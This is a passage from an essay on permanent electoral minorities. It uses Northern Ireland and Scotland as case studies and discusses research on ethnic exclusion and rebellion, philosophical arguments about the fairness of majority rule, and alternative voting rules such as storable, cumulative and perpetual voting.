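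### Northern Ireland

The Ulster Unionist Party never won fewer than 32 of the 52 seats in the lower house of Northern Ireland's parliament between 1921 and 1972. Catholics made up about a third of the population. In 1929 the government replaced proportional representation with single-member districts. This made little difference to the nationalists in parliament, because a third of the population could not have become a majority under any electoral system. They won 12 seats in 1925, counting republicans, and 11 in 1929. But the change did help settle results in advance. In 1933, candidates took 33 of the 52 seats unopposed, so most people had no chance to vote, and a count like Hajnal's would have missed them.

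The nationalists gained very little by sitting in parliament. Historians usually cite the Wild Birds Protection Act of 1931 as the only law they initiated. Their party refused the title of official opposition for more than forty years, accepted it in 1965, and gave it up in 1968.

Where Catholics were in the majority, some councils were still in unionist hands. The Cameron Commission, which the Northern Ireland government appointed in 1969 to investigate the disturbances of the previous months, published figures for the city of Londonderry, which nationalists call Derry:

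| Ward | Catholic voters | Other voters | Councillors elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 10,047 | 1,138 | 8 non-unionist |
| North | 2,530 | 3,946 | 8 unionist |
| Waterside | 1,852 | 3,697 | 4 unionist |
| Whole city | 14,429 | 8,781 | 8 non-unionist, 12 unionist |

Catholics had 62% of the votes but 40% of the seats on the council, which allocated houses and jobs. They lost in the Belfast parliament because they were a minority, but unionists had caused their defeat on the council by the way they drew the ward boundaries. The government also had emergency powers to imprison people without trial, and used them mainly against nationalists.

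Richard Rose, a political scientist, surveyed 1,291 adults in the spring and summer of 1968, and published the results in *Governing Without Consensus* (1971). He asked whether, on balance, they approved of Northern Ireland's constitutional position:

| | Approve | Disapprove | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protestants | 68% | 10% | 22% |
| Catholics | 33% | 34% | 32% |

After 47 years without a win, as many Catholics approved of the constitution as disapproved of it. The gap in approval between them and the winning side was very large by the standards of ordinary elections, but Catholics were far from united in rejecting the state. The "don't know" answers are hard to interpret because some Catholics may have been indifferent, while others may not have wanted to tell a stranger that they opposed the state.

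Rose also asked whether people would be right to take any measures necessary to get their way on the constitution. 13% of Catholics said so about ending the partition of Ireland, compared with 52% of Protestants about keeping Northern Ireland Protestant. The permanent winners were much more willing to endorse such measures than the permanent losers. Przeworski's theory allows for this, since a side that always wins has more to lose from a change of rules. However, the two questions were not exactly parallel, and "any measures" could mean things short of violence.

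The interviews finished just before the conflict began. In October 1968 the police attacked a civil rights march in Derry, and over the following thirty years the Troubles killed more than 3,500 people. The nationalists' chances of winning were no worse in 1969 than in 1929, so their permanent minority status alone cannot explain why violence broke out when it did.

An earlier Irish Republican Army campaign, from 1956 to 1962, had faded, and the IRA itself blamed a lack of public support. The situation changed in the late 1960s, when a civil rights movement demanded equal treatment and loyalist crowds and the police responded with force. In August 1971 the government began imprisoning suspects without trial, and soldiers seized 342 people on the first day, nearly all from the nationalist side. Political violence killed roughly 30 people in the first seven months of 1971, roughly 140 in the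 last five, and nearly 500 in 1972, when London suspended the parliament in Belfast.

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 gave nationalists a guaranteed place in government and a veto on key decisions through cross-community voting. It also provided that Northern Ireland would join the Republic if a majority voted to do so. In a referendum, 71% of voters approved the agreement, and exit polling suggested that nearly all Catholics but only a small majority of Protestants had voted yes. Because the agreement improved both nationalists' position as a minority and their prospect of winning, nobody can tell which did more to win Catholics over.

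Nationalists' prospects of winning have improved since then. In the 2021 census, 45.7% of people were Catholic or had a Catholic upbringing, and 43.5% had a Protestant or other Christian background. Sinn Féin, which wants a united Ireland, became the largest party in the Assembly in 2022. Surveys for the *Irish Times* and ARINS, an academic project on the future of the island, found that support for unity rose from 27% that year to 34% in 2024, while support for staying in the United Kingdom fell from 50% to 48%. If hope of winning keeps nationalists patient, these figures should reassure them.

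The same figures worry unionists. In the surveys, about three in ten Protestants said they would find a vote for unity almost impossible to accept. They have never suffered this defeat, and it would be irreversible in practice, so they could not console themselves, as losers usually can, that the other side's victory is temporary.

### Scotland

For 18 years Scotland had governments that most Scottish voters had opposed, without the sectarian division or the repression:

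| Election | Conservative share of the Scottish vote | Conservative seats in Scotland | Conservative seats in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 31% | 22 of 71 | 339 of 635 |
| 1983 | 28% | 21 of 72 | 397 of 650 |
| 1987 | 24% | 10 of 72 | 376 of 650 |
| 1992 | 26% | 11 of 72 | 336 of 651 |
| 1997 | 18% | 0 of 72 | 165 of 659 |

The numbers are less dramatic when counted in Hajnal's way. Between 69% and 76% of Scottish voters chose a party that did not enter government in each of the first four elections. But the Conservatives never won more than 44% of the vote across the United Kingdom, so at least 56% of all voters lost too, including most voters in England. Scots were more likely to lose than the English, but they were a distinct group of losers because they saw Scotland as a nation that ought to choose its own government.

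The poll tax added to Scottish discontent. The government introduced this flat charge on nearly every adult in Scotland in 1989, a year before England and Wales, and hundreds of thousands of Scots did not pay. They accepted two of the three parts of losers' consent, the election results and the government's right to office, but refused to obey one of its laws. Nearly all Labour and Liberal Democrat MPs from Scotland signed the Claim of Right, which asserted that the Scottish people were entitled to decide their own form of government.

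Many Scots already wanted self-government before the Conservatives took office in 1979. In a referendum that March, 51.6% of those voting backed a Scottish assembly, but they made up only about a third of the electorate, short of the 40% the law required. In September 1997, 74.3% voted for a parliament. Support for full independence in election surveys rose from about 7% in 1979 to about a quarter in 1997.

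Four defeats in a row may not explain the whole rise, because other things changed too. Labour was divided over the assembly in 1979 but united behind the parliament in 1997, and the second vote took place in the first months of a popular government that supported the parliament. Manufacturing and mining had also collapsed, which many Scots blamed on the Conservatives and which would have angered them even after a single defeat.

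Wales, like Scotland, voted Labour and got Conservative governments, and its support for an assembly rose from 20% in 1979 to just over 50% in 1997, a larger swing than Scotland's. The north-east of England also voted Labour and got Conservative governments, but in 2004 78% of its voters rejected an elected assembly. Labour had been in power for seven years by then, which weakens the comparison, but the results suggest that repeated defeat produces a demand for self-government mainly where people already think of themselves as a nation.

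Losing voters in Scotland always had a prospect of winning, since most of them supported Labour, the main alternative government, which won by a landslide in 1997. The plan for a Scottish Parliament still went ahead, but the new parliament did not end disaffection from London. In the 2019 Scottish Social Attitudes survey, when the Conservatives were again governing without a majority in Scotland, 61% of people trusted the Scottish Government to act in Scotland's interests at least most of the time, compared with 15% for the UK government.

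### Exclusion from power and rebellion

Most disaffected minorities never come close to rebellion, and people who distrust a government can still be loyal to the institutions that restrain it. The African losers who were less inclined than winners to consent to the government's authority were also more willing to defend the courts, the independent media and the elected legislature against interference by politicians, according to *Critical Citizens and Submissive Subjects* (2009), the published version of Moehler's study. These losers were supporters of defeated parties and not necessarily ethnic minorities.

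In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min used Ethnic Power Relations, a database in which experts record how much access each politically relevant ethnic group in the world had to central state power in each year from 1946 to 2005. A group's representatives might monopolise power, share it as senior or junior partners, or have none, and in the worst cases the state actively discriminated against the group. The researchers then looked at which groups went on to fight the government.

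Groups were more likely to start an armed conflict the more fully the state excluded them, especially if they had recently lost power. Larger groups and groups that had fought before were also more likely to rebel. These patterns fit the loser's calculation, since an excluded group has less to lose and a larger one can expect to gain more from a revolt.

The risk of rebellion was highest among groups that had just lost power, much as the most dissatisfied Danes were those whose party had lost the mayor's office. This does not fit well with the idea that defeats accumulate. If each year of exclusion added to a group's anger, the groups excluded longest would be the most likely to rebel. Groups that have recently governed also still have officers, money and contacts, so they may rebel because they have the means. A group that has been powerless for generations may be just as aggrieved but unable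 to act on it.

James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) examined 127 civil wars and found that poverty and weak states predicted where they broke out much better than ethnic and religious divisions or the denial of minority rights, which did little to predict it. Part of the disagreement over grievance is about measurement, because they compared whole countries, whereas the newer database follows each group. In national averages, a country that excludes one minority from government and includes five looks much the same as one that excludes none.

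Governments may also exclude groups because they expect them to rebel. Julian Wucherpfennig, Philipp Hunziker and Cederman (2016) separated this from the effect of exclusion on conflict by using differences between the British and French empires, which favoured different kinds of groups for reasons that predated any later rebellion. Their estimates suggested that earlier work had, if anything, understated how far inclusion prevents conflict.

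The database is seriously limited as evidence on losers' consent. It records access to state power whether or not there were elections, so many of its excluded groups lived under dictatorships and never lost a vote. The experts who rated the groups also knew which of them had rebelled, and may have been more likely to classify those groups as excluded. The usual explanation is that exclusion breeds grievances and grievances breed rebellion, but Juon notes that direct evidence on attitudes is rare, because surveys seldom reach people in the years before a civil war.

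### Separating defeat from discrimination, poverty and repression

Groups that always lose elections are often poorer than the majority, and officials and employers often treat them worse. Poverty and mistreatment could each lower their opinion of the regime. Losing may also cause some of the poverty and mistreatment, since a government that never needs a group's votes has little reason to build it houses or restrain the police. A statistical comparison that controls for poverty can therefore hide part of losing's effect on their opinion of the regime, while one that doesn't can attribute to losing effects that have other causes.

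*Ethnicity, inequality, and perceived electoral fairness* (2020) comes closest to separating two of these. It combined the Ethnic Power Relations database with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries how fair their elections are. Poorer members of groups without representation in government thought elections were significantly less fair than members of represented groups did, while richer members' views did not differ from those of represented groups.

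Losing alone does not explain the discontent, because the rich were not unhappy even though their group had lost just as often. The result suggests that exclusion hurts mainly people who depend on the government and have no other way to protect themselves. A lawyer from an excluded group, for example, can pay for a private school or call an official she knows. Alternatively, members of an excluded minority may get rich by accepting the regime, so that their approval is a condition of their wealth.

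Gold (2012) found in Afrobarometer surveys that perceived economic and political inequalities between ethnic groups explained much of the variation in satisfaction with democracy. A group's sense of unfairness is a plausible cause of its discontent, but discontent can also produce a sense of unfairness, because people who are already angry with the government tend to see unfairness everywhere. Batrićević, Vujović and Janković argue for a cause unrelated to elections. On their account, hostility from members of other ethnic groups attacks a person's dignity, and she then thinks less of a democracy that was supposed to guarantee her equal treatment. A minority could experience this hostility whether or not its party was in government.

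Northern Ireland and Scotland combined these conditions differently. Catholics in Northern Ireland suffered all of them at once. The Scots also lost repeatedly, but the state neither repressed them nor denied them individual rights, and it gave them 11% of the seats in parliament for 9% of the population. They responded by campaigning for new institutions through votes and tax refusal. Two cases cannot prove a rule, and the Scots could hope for a Labour government. But the contrast fits the view that lasting defeat produces demands to change the system and that violence requires something more, usually repression or the collapse of a group's power.

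In Northern Ireland after 1969, the government gave every adult a vote in local elections and took public housing away from the councils, while nationalists remained shut out of office. If discrimination had been their main grievance, their support for the state should have recovered. It did not, but the reforms coincided with curfews, internment and the shooting of unarmed demonstrators in Derry on Bloody Sunday in January 1972, so the effect of the reforms cannot be isolated.

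A better test would be to survey a minority just before and just after it enters government, when little else has had time to change. In June 2021 Ra'am became the first independent Arab party to join a governing coalition in Israel, where Arab citizens are about a fifth of the population. Its entry could not change their incomes or the behaviour of the police within a few weeks. Surveying the same Arab citizens just before and just after would therefore isolate the effect of sharing power, as New Zealand's unexpected change of government isolated the effect of losing it. The coalition lasted about a year, so a third round of interviews after its fall could have shown whether losing power again left them worse off than if they had never shared it.

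## Is it unfair to outvote the same minority every time?

A survey can show whether members of a permanent minority accept their position, but not whether that position is fair. Defenders of majority rule say it is, because every member of the minority had one vote, like everyone else, and more people voted the other way. The best argument for this view is based on which voting rule people would choose before they knew how often they would win.

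### Choosing a rule before knowing your side

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many members of a community should have to agree before a decision binds them all. He considered the question from the position of someone who does not know what the community will vote on or what she will think of it. She wants to get her way as often as possible, and she fails when the community adopts a proposal she opposes or rejects one she supports.

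Suppose a community has five members, each equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, independently of the others. If a proposal needs three votes to pass, a member gets her way whenever at least two of the other four agree with her, which happens 69% of the time. That falls to 62.5% if a proposal needs four votes and to 53% if it needs all five. A higher threshold protects her from proposals she dislikes but blocks even more of those she likes. Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that simple majority rule is the only rule that does best on this test.

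The result holds even if people's opinions are related. Majority rule pleases the larger side in every vote, so no other rule produces more wins in total. Anyone who is equally likely to be any member of the community can therefore expect the most wins under majority rule. But this reasoning applies only to someone who does not know which member she will be. A Catholic in Northern Ireland in 1921 already knew which member he was, so an average that included the unionists' victories did not help him.

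### Sixty winners and forty losers

The 100 people in the earlier example vote on ten yes-or-no questions, each of which splits them 60 to 40. In one community the sides reshuffle at random before every vote, and in the other the same 60 people always vote together.

| Votes won out of ten | People, if sides reshuffle (about) | People, if sides are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 40 |
| 1 to 3 | 5 | 0 |
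| 4 to 8 | 90 | 0 |
| 9 or 10 | 5 | 60 |
| Average number of wins | 6 | 6 |

The average is six in both communities, so it cannot reveal a permanent minority.

Someone choosing between the communities without knowing her place in either would probably care about the difference, because in the second she has a 40% chance of never winning. The two are equally good on Rae's test, which counts only the expected number of wins. But if a first win is worth more to her than a tenth, she should accept a lower average to avoid the risk of never winning. Each time the 40 get their way, 20 fewer people win that vote, so the average falls by 0.2. If the 40 decided four of the ten questions, the majority would win six times and the minority four, for an average of 5.2.

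### Do equal votes settle the matter?

Defenders of majority rule can reply that fairness depends on how a community treats people, not on how often they win, and that giving everyone an equal vote treats them equally. The mathematician Kenneth May gave this reply a formal basis in 1952 by showing that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, favours neither option and always responds when someone changes their vote.

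But the equality that May required is stricter than giving every voter the same role. Bartholdi, Hann‐Caruthers and colleagues (2021) showed in *Equitable Voting Rules* that many rules besides majority rule also do that. For example, nine people could divide into three committees of three, and the option that carries two committees would win. No voter has a better position than any other, yet four votes are enough to win if two fall in each of two committees. Under such rules, the winning group can be a tiny fraction of a large electorate, but never smaller than the square root of the electorate's size, which is 1,000 people in an electorate of one million.

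Saunders gives a simpler example in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. Everyone votes, and one ballot drawn at random decides the question, so every voter has the same chance of deciding it. In the community with fixed sides, the 40 would win about four votes in ten, and their chance of losing all ten would fall from 100% to 0.6%. Equal treatment therefore cannot be the whole case for majority rule. Its defenders also need to appeal to the average number of wins per voter, which the lottery would cut from 6 to 5.2.

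In *Is Democracy Special?* (1979), the political theorist Brian Barry asked why majority rule seems so natural. He imagined five people in a railway compartment with no sign about smoking, where some want to smoke and the others object. Barry argued that a vote looks like the obvious solution because of features that politics often lacks, such as the fact that nobody's vital interests are at stake. A vote would be much less attractive to a passenger with severe asthma. It would also be less attractive if the same five people travelled together every day and the same two always lost.

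One difficulty is that anybody can call an interest vital. If each person judges their own case, anyone who minds losing can refuse to be bound by the vote, and voting exists partly to settle such disputes. Barry's point still holds if a constitution or a court lists the vital interests in advance, but then the minority depends on whoever writes the list.

### Taking turns

The legal scholar Lani Guinier opens *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994) with a puzzle from a children's magazine. Six children are choosing a game. Four want to play tag and two want to play hide-and-seek. The magazine asked readers which game they would play, and Guinier's four-year-old son answered that they would play both, first tag and then hide-and-seek. She also describes a Chicago high school where the final-year class voted on the music for its dance. The black students kept being outvoted, and in 1991 they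 held their own dance.

Guinier objects to majority rule only in cases like these. In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, she explains that winner-takes-all elections rest on assumptions that fail under a permanent majority. Voters who lose in their own district can normally hope that like-minded voters elsewhere have elected someone who will speak for them. But if the same majority wins 51% in each of ten districts, it takes all ten seats, and the other 49% depend on its goodwill. In *Tests of Political Fairness*, she proposes to put proportionality and "the notion of taking turns" at the centre of representation.

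President Clinton nominated Lani Guinier to run the Justice Department's civil rights division in 1993, then withdrew the nomination and described some of her principles as anti-democratic. The serious version of this complaint is that whenever a minority takes its turn, a smaller group overrules a larger one. Rosebury points out in *The Moral Weight of a Democratic Majority* that citizens have equal moral standing even when they belong to a majority. If four children want to play tag and two want hide-and-seek, the four also count, and splitting the time equally gives the two more than their one-third share.

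That argument is about how many turns the minority should get, and giving the minority a proportional share answers it. If the 40 decide four questions in ten, members of the majority still win more often than anyone else. They sometimes lose, but so do people in the reshuffling community, who keep their standing.

Turn-taking works even less well when decisions are hard to reverse or differ in importance. Northern Ireland, for example, could not belong to the United Kingdom for six years and then to the Republic of Ireland for four. And if decisions differ in importance, a majority could keep control of the police and the schools and give the minority its turns on minor matters, such as the colour of park benches.

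### More say for those with more at stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose giving people power in proportion to their stakes, meaning how much a decision affects their interests, not how strongly they feel about it. They argue that equal power shows little respect for people with a lot to lose if it lets people whom the decision barely affects control them. Proportional power also gives everyone more control over their own lives. Liberal rights follow the same principle, since a person's beliefs and movements mostly affect her.

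Their third argument is a theorem about weighted votes. Each voter gets a weight equal to what she would gain or lose depending on which of two options wins. If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the larger weighted vote does more good in total. Suppose a new road would benefit 60 people by 1 unit each and cost the other 40 people 3 units each. With equal votes the road wins 60 to 40, and the community ends up 60 units worse off. With weighted votes it loses 120 to 60. Under weighted voting, the 40 win whenever each has more than one and a half times as much at stake as each of the 60.

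Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people would still need to vote even if officials could measure how much a decision matters to each person. We often know that without knowing which side someone is on. Everyone in a village can see that a bypass matters most to the families along the route, but some of them may want it and others may not.

Who would set the weights is a harder question, because in a divided country the majority would probably control that too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer their principle as a general direction rather than a ready-made system, and note that people already apply it loosely through local government and minority protections.

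The principle also helps permanent minorities less than it appears to. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes in general elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal. If all 100 people have the same stake in all ten questions, they all get equal votes, and the 40 in the minority still lose every time.

The theorem does allow a benefit to count for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This could help the 40, although Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not apply it to a run of votes. Suppose everyone starts with one unit of well-being, each win adds another, and a person's weight is the amount a win would add to the square root of her total. The same win then counts for less as she becomes better off. After the 60 win the first two votes, they have three units each, while the 40 still have one. Winning the third vote would add 0.27 for each of the 60 and 0.41 for each of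 the 40, so the minority wins with a combined weight of 16.6 against 16.1. If voting continues this way, the 40 also win the seventh and tenth votes, which makes three out of ten. They win these votes only because the community counts past defeats when it measures how well off people are.

### Authority over people who never win

The philosopher Thomas Christiano asks whether a permanent minority has the same duty to obey as everyone else. People disagree about what is good for their society, and even honest people tend to see it from their own position. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano argues that democracy has value in itself because it publicly treats citizens as equals by giving each an equal say. Someone who ignores a democratic decision puts her own judgement above everybody else's. A law can therefore be unjust and still keep its authority if the procedure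 was fair, as Ten discusses in *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (2011).

According to a summary of Christiano's argument in *The Constitution of Equality*, a democracy has no authority to violate democratic or liberal rights, and its authority is weaker when it creates a persistent minority (many philosophers' term for a permanent one). On this view, people who never win live in a society that others have arranged to fit the majority's views, and an equal say does not benefit them as it does everyone else.

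Christiano's critics can answer that losing gives a minority a reason to try harder to persuade people or bargain with them, as any other group must. The 40 in the example need to win over only 11 of the 60. Persuasion sometimes works even for groups that look hopelessly outnumbered. In Ireland, sex between men was a crime until 1993, and in 2015 62% of voters approved same-sex marriage, although gay people are a small share of the population.

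But persuasion is least likely to work where the two sides want incompatible things because of who they are. Unionists understood what nationalists wanted and opposed it. Bargaining needs something to trade, and a majority of 60 that sticks together does not need the minority's votes. The definition in *Does Political Equality Require Equal Power?* (Mráz 2023), which follows Christiano, covers only groups that cannot join coalitions without giving up their defining political views. The objection therefore applies to groups that could win allies but have failed to. It is hard to know in advance which groups those are, since few people in 1985 would have predicted the Irish result.

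Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution to the problem*, argues that countries can solve the problem of permanent minorities by using simple majority rule more often. Everyone has several identities, he says, so if citizens vote frequently on separate questions, nobody will always be in the minority. He thinks the problem is most serious where people only elect representatives every few years.

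This is a good argument for separating questions, because a voter who belongs to a religious minority may be in the majority on pensions. But separating them does not guarantee that anyone wins on what matters most to them. Swiss citizens vote on national questions several times a year, and in 2009, 57.5% of voters supported a ban on new minarets. A Swiss Muslim may well have been on the winning side in other votes, but those wins did little to make up for the ban.

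### The power of numbers

The political philosopher Arash Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that members of a permanent minority have less power than other citizens, whereas most of these positions assume that they have equal power and a different complaint. In his view, people have more power when a majority tends to share their preferences across a wide range of issues, even if they don't influence what the majority wants. He calls this the power of numbers. If he is right, majority rule can violate political equality, and democracy sometimes requires institutions, such as federalism, that many people see as departures from it.

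Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, test the claim on an electorate of 2,000,001 white and 1,000,000 black voters that regularly votes on white supremacy, with every white voter in favour and every black voter against. They agree that each black voter has an objection, but doubt that it concerns her individual power. To measure one person's power, they ask what would happen if she voted differently and everyone else voted as before. A voter of either race who switched sides would change whether she was on the winning side, but not the result, so black and white voters have practically the same individual power.

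Abizadeh's claim instead requires that if one white voter had opposed the measure, the others would have too, because the same social causes shape all their votes. Ingham and Kolodny compare this to a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather.

They also describe a voter who loses more often than others but has more power. Voters 4 and 5 always oppose voter 1, while voters 2 and 3 vote together and side with her 40% of the time, so she loses six votes in ten. But whenever voters 2 and 3 join her, the result is 3 to 2 and her vote decides it. Voter 5 is usually on the winning side, but his vote never decides anything, because whenever his side wins, it wins 4 to 1.

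The objection is strong against a claim about individuals, but Ingham and Kolodny acknowledge that it leaves room for a complaint about groups, because the white voters together decide every result and the black voters together decide none. In a large electorate hardly anyone casts a deciding vote, so most people who value their vote must care about what it achieves together with other votes. The complaint can also rest on what the majority does with its victories.

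Mráz avoids the dispute by separating power from status. He accepts that permanent minorities have equal power under majority rule, but thinks they may need more than equal power, perhaps forever, to have equal status. He still considers unequal power a loss, so he thinks a country should resort to it only if nothing else will secure the minority's equal status.

### Which minorities have a claim?

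If losing every time were enough to earn compensation, a country would owe something to every group with unpopular opinions. Abizadeh does not want to compensate libertarians or Bolsheviks, so he counts a group only if its members vote alike because of their position in society, such as their language, ethnicity, race, class or region. Ingham and Kolodny reply that a million loyal Bolsheviks could lose just as predictably, and that Abizadeh's reasoning about power would also apply to them. The fact that a Bolshevik could change his mind may not be enough to distinguish the cases, since many religious believers would say the same about themselves, and few people would conclude that a religious minority has no claim to compensation.

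Some permanent minorities deserve to lose. Americans who want racial segregation back lose every time, and nobody owes them a turn at winning. On Christiano's account, no majority has authority over the rights of others, so a minority taking its turn would have none either. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reach a similar result by using a theory of justice to measure people's stakes in a decision, since such a theory need not count a wish to control other people's lives. A group with hateful views can still have a fair claim on roads and schools. But a majority may call a minority's demands unjust because doing so is convenient, as many unionists did when they treated nationalists as disloyal.

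Special protection can also go to the wrong minority. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, distinguishes institutions that protect individual rights or religious and linguistic groups from those that protect legislative minorities, rural areas or armies. In the 1920s and 1930s, Southern senators in the United States stopped laws against lynching with the filibuster, which lets a minority hold up a bill by refusing to end debate. The senators represented a regional minority, but the black Southerners whom the bills would have protected were a minority with a far better claim to protection. *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026), a reply to a critic in the same journal, accepts that democracies need some limits on majorities but opposes designs that let a party with fewer votes repeatedly block or govern the majority.

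Even a deserving minority can create another minority when it gains its own territory. Protestants, most of them unionists, were about a quarter of the population of Ireland before partition. Their own parliament in Belfast kept them from becoming a permanent minority, but it made Catholics in the north a permanent minority instead.

### Unfair treatment and unrest

The threat of rebellion is a poor test of unfairness, though people who complain about permanent minorities often warn that excluded groups will rebel. A group may accept unfair treatment because it is too weak to revolt. A third of Northern Ireland's Catholics approved of the constitution in 1968, but the ward boundaries in Derry were still unjust. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention the harder case of women who support decisions that keep them subordinate. People may be wronged without objecting because they have adjusted their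 hopes to what they can get.

A group can also threaten the peace when nobody has wronged it. Abraham Lincoln won the American presidency in 1860 without appearing on the ballot in ten Southern states, and seven states seceded before he took office. Their leaders had lost one election, but they feared that the free states would outvote them from then on and end slavery.

A government that cares only about stability will give the most to the groups that can cause the most trouble. Bosnia's constitution, which came out of the 1995 peace agreement, divides the three-member presidency among Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, whose armies had fought the war. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not run for the presidency. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination.

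## Which voting rules give a lasting minority a share of the decisions?

Bosnia's constitution shares the presidency among three named peoples, so people outside those groups get no share of it. Other voting rules can give a lasting minority a share of the decisions while naming no group and treating all voters alike. The minority gains influence either by concentrating its votes or because the rule adjusts for its past defeats, so it can win some decisions even if the majority never changes.

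### Saving votes for the questions that matter most

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005. Each voter gets a stock of votes to use on a series of yes-or-no questions and can cast more on some than on others. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) uses an example in which 100 citizens vote on three proposals, with 55 citizens in favor of all three and 45 against all three. Under majority rule the 55 would win every time, however many proposals there were.

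The two groups don't care equally about each proposal, however. Suppose that everyone has one regular vote on each proposal plus two bonus votes, and puts both bonus votes on the proposal they care about most:

| Proposal | Value of winning to each of the 55 | Value of winning to each of the 45 | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 | 45 | Passes |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 55 | 45 | Passes |
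| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 | 135 | Fails |

The minority wins the proposal that matters most to it, and the total value to all 100 citizens is 410, compared with 330 under majority rule. The 55 could have won the third proposal by 165 votes to 135 if they had put their own bonus votes on it. Because the 55 hold more votes overall, the 45 can win a proposal only when the 55 care less about it.

Real voters learn about proposals one at a time and must decide whether to use their votes now or save them. Casella and colleagues tested how people make this choice with 167 students in California and at Princeton. In most sessions, committees of five, split three against two, voted on two proposals in a row. A computer showed each student how much a win would be worth to her, from 1 to 100, and she had two bonus votes. The best strategy for a minority member was to cast both on the first proposal if a win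 was worth more than 50 to her, and otherwise to save both for the second.

In some sessions all members of a group valued a proposal equally, and in others the computer drew a separate value for each person. The results for committees of five were:

| | Group members share the same values | Each member has her own value |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the minority won | 22–26% | about 15% |
| A minority member's payoff, as a share of a majority member's | 32–44% | 16–20% |

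The minority would have won nothing under majority rule. Compared with majority rule, storable votes raised total welfare by 2 points when group members had the same values and lowered it by 10 points when they did not. On this scale, 0 means deciding by coin toss and 100 means always deciding for the side with more at stake.

Storable votes therefore work best for a minority whose members agree about which questions matter most, such as a language group that cares above all about its schools. If their priorities differ, members spend their votes on different questions. The welfare argument also fails in a very large electorate if each person's priorities are unrelated to everyone else's, because the average value of winning is about the same in both groups and the larger group nearly always has more at stake in total.

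A minority can also be too small to benefit. If 100 people vote on two proposals, each with one regular vote per proposal and two bonus votes, a majority of 60 has 240 votes and can cast 120 on each proposal. The other 40 can cast at most 120 votes on one proposal, so if the majority splits its votes evenly, they can only tie, and any smaller minority will lose. Longer agendas and more bonus votes per person reduce the size a minority needs to win.

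Using bonus votes badly hurts the minority far more than the majority. When group members shared the same values, a minority member who always split her bonus votes would lose about half of her expected payoff, while a majority member would lose 8%. Groups whose members could message one another made fewer mistakes, so a minority with a well-organised party would probably do better.

Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, tried a simpler version during Columbia University's 2006 student elections, asking voters which contest they would choose for a single bonus vote. In simulations based on the answers, a minority with particularly intense preferences had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, total welfare rose 85% to 95% of the time. The bonus vote was hypothetical, though, so students had no reason to misrepresent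 what they cared about.

### Giving one candidate every vote

Cumulative voting, which Guinier advocated, uses the same idea to elect several representatives at once. Each voter has as many votes as there are seats and can give them all to one candidate.

Chilton County, Alabama, adopted cumulative voting after Black residents sued over how it elected its commission and school board. Under the old system, everyone in the county could vote for a candidate for each numbered seat, so a white majority that voted together could fill every seat. The county admitted that this violated the Voting Rights Act, and the two sides agreed on seven-member bodies elected by cumulative voting. The federal district court for the Middle District of Alabama approved the settlement in *Dillard v. Chilton County Bd. of Educ* (1988).

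The court judged the plan by its "threshold of exclusion", the share of voters that guarantees a seat however everyone else votes. Under cumulative voting, that share is just over 1/(1 + the number of seats), so just over 12.5% for seven seats. Among 1,000 voters with seven votes each, 126 can give one candidate 882 votes. To keep her from winning a seat, the other 874 voters would need seven candidates ahead of her, but their 6,118 votes, split evenly, give each only 874. With 125 supporters, she could be held to a tie at 875 votes each.

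Black residents made up 11.86% of the county's population, slightly less than the threshold. The court approved the plan anyway, because it took the other voters' behaviour into account and thought the worst case was not the only realistic one. The result supported the court's view. Bobby Agee won a seat in 1988 and became the first African American commissioner of the century, according to FairVote's *Cumulative Voting in an Alabama County*. FairVote's *Cumulative Elections in Alabama* (2004) reports that he was re-elected in 2004 with 10.86% of the votes, the second-highest total, and that most Black voters gave him all seven of their votes while some white voters also supported him. FairVote campaigns for this kind of reform, but the election results are easy to check.

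A Black-majority district would not have worked in Chilton County because Black residents lived all over the county. The district that some of them proposed instead had about 11,000 of the county's 30,610 people, roughly twice what a five-district plan allows. Cumulative voting suits minorities like this one, who don't live close enough together to control a district. *Racial Vote-Dilution Lawsuit Transforms Small Town City Council* (Tyler, 2020) reports that in Pleasant Grove, a city also in Alabama, no non-white candidate had won a council seat since 1937. That changed after the city agreed to give each voter five votes to distribute among the candidates.

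As in Congress, the other six commissioners can still outvote a minority's representative every time. Cumulative voting helps the minority more if those six are divided and need the representative's vote.

### Weighting voters by their past wins

Perpetual voting shares the decisions between the majority and the minority. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner 2020) introduces it with the example of five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian food. Under majority rule they would go to a French restaurant every time, but most people would think it fairer to go to an Indian one two weeks out of five.

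One of his rules gives each voter a weight of 1/(1 + past wins), where a win is any earlier decision that went the way she wanted. The option with the largest total weight wins. This is what happens in the first four decisions if the same 60 people always disagree with the other 40:

| Decision | Weight of each of the 60 | Weight of each of the 40 | Total for the 60 | Total for the 40 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
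| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 40 | The 60 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 30 | 40 | The 40 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 30 | 20 | The 60 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 20 | 20 | Tie, which goes to the 60 |

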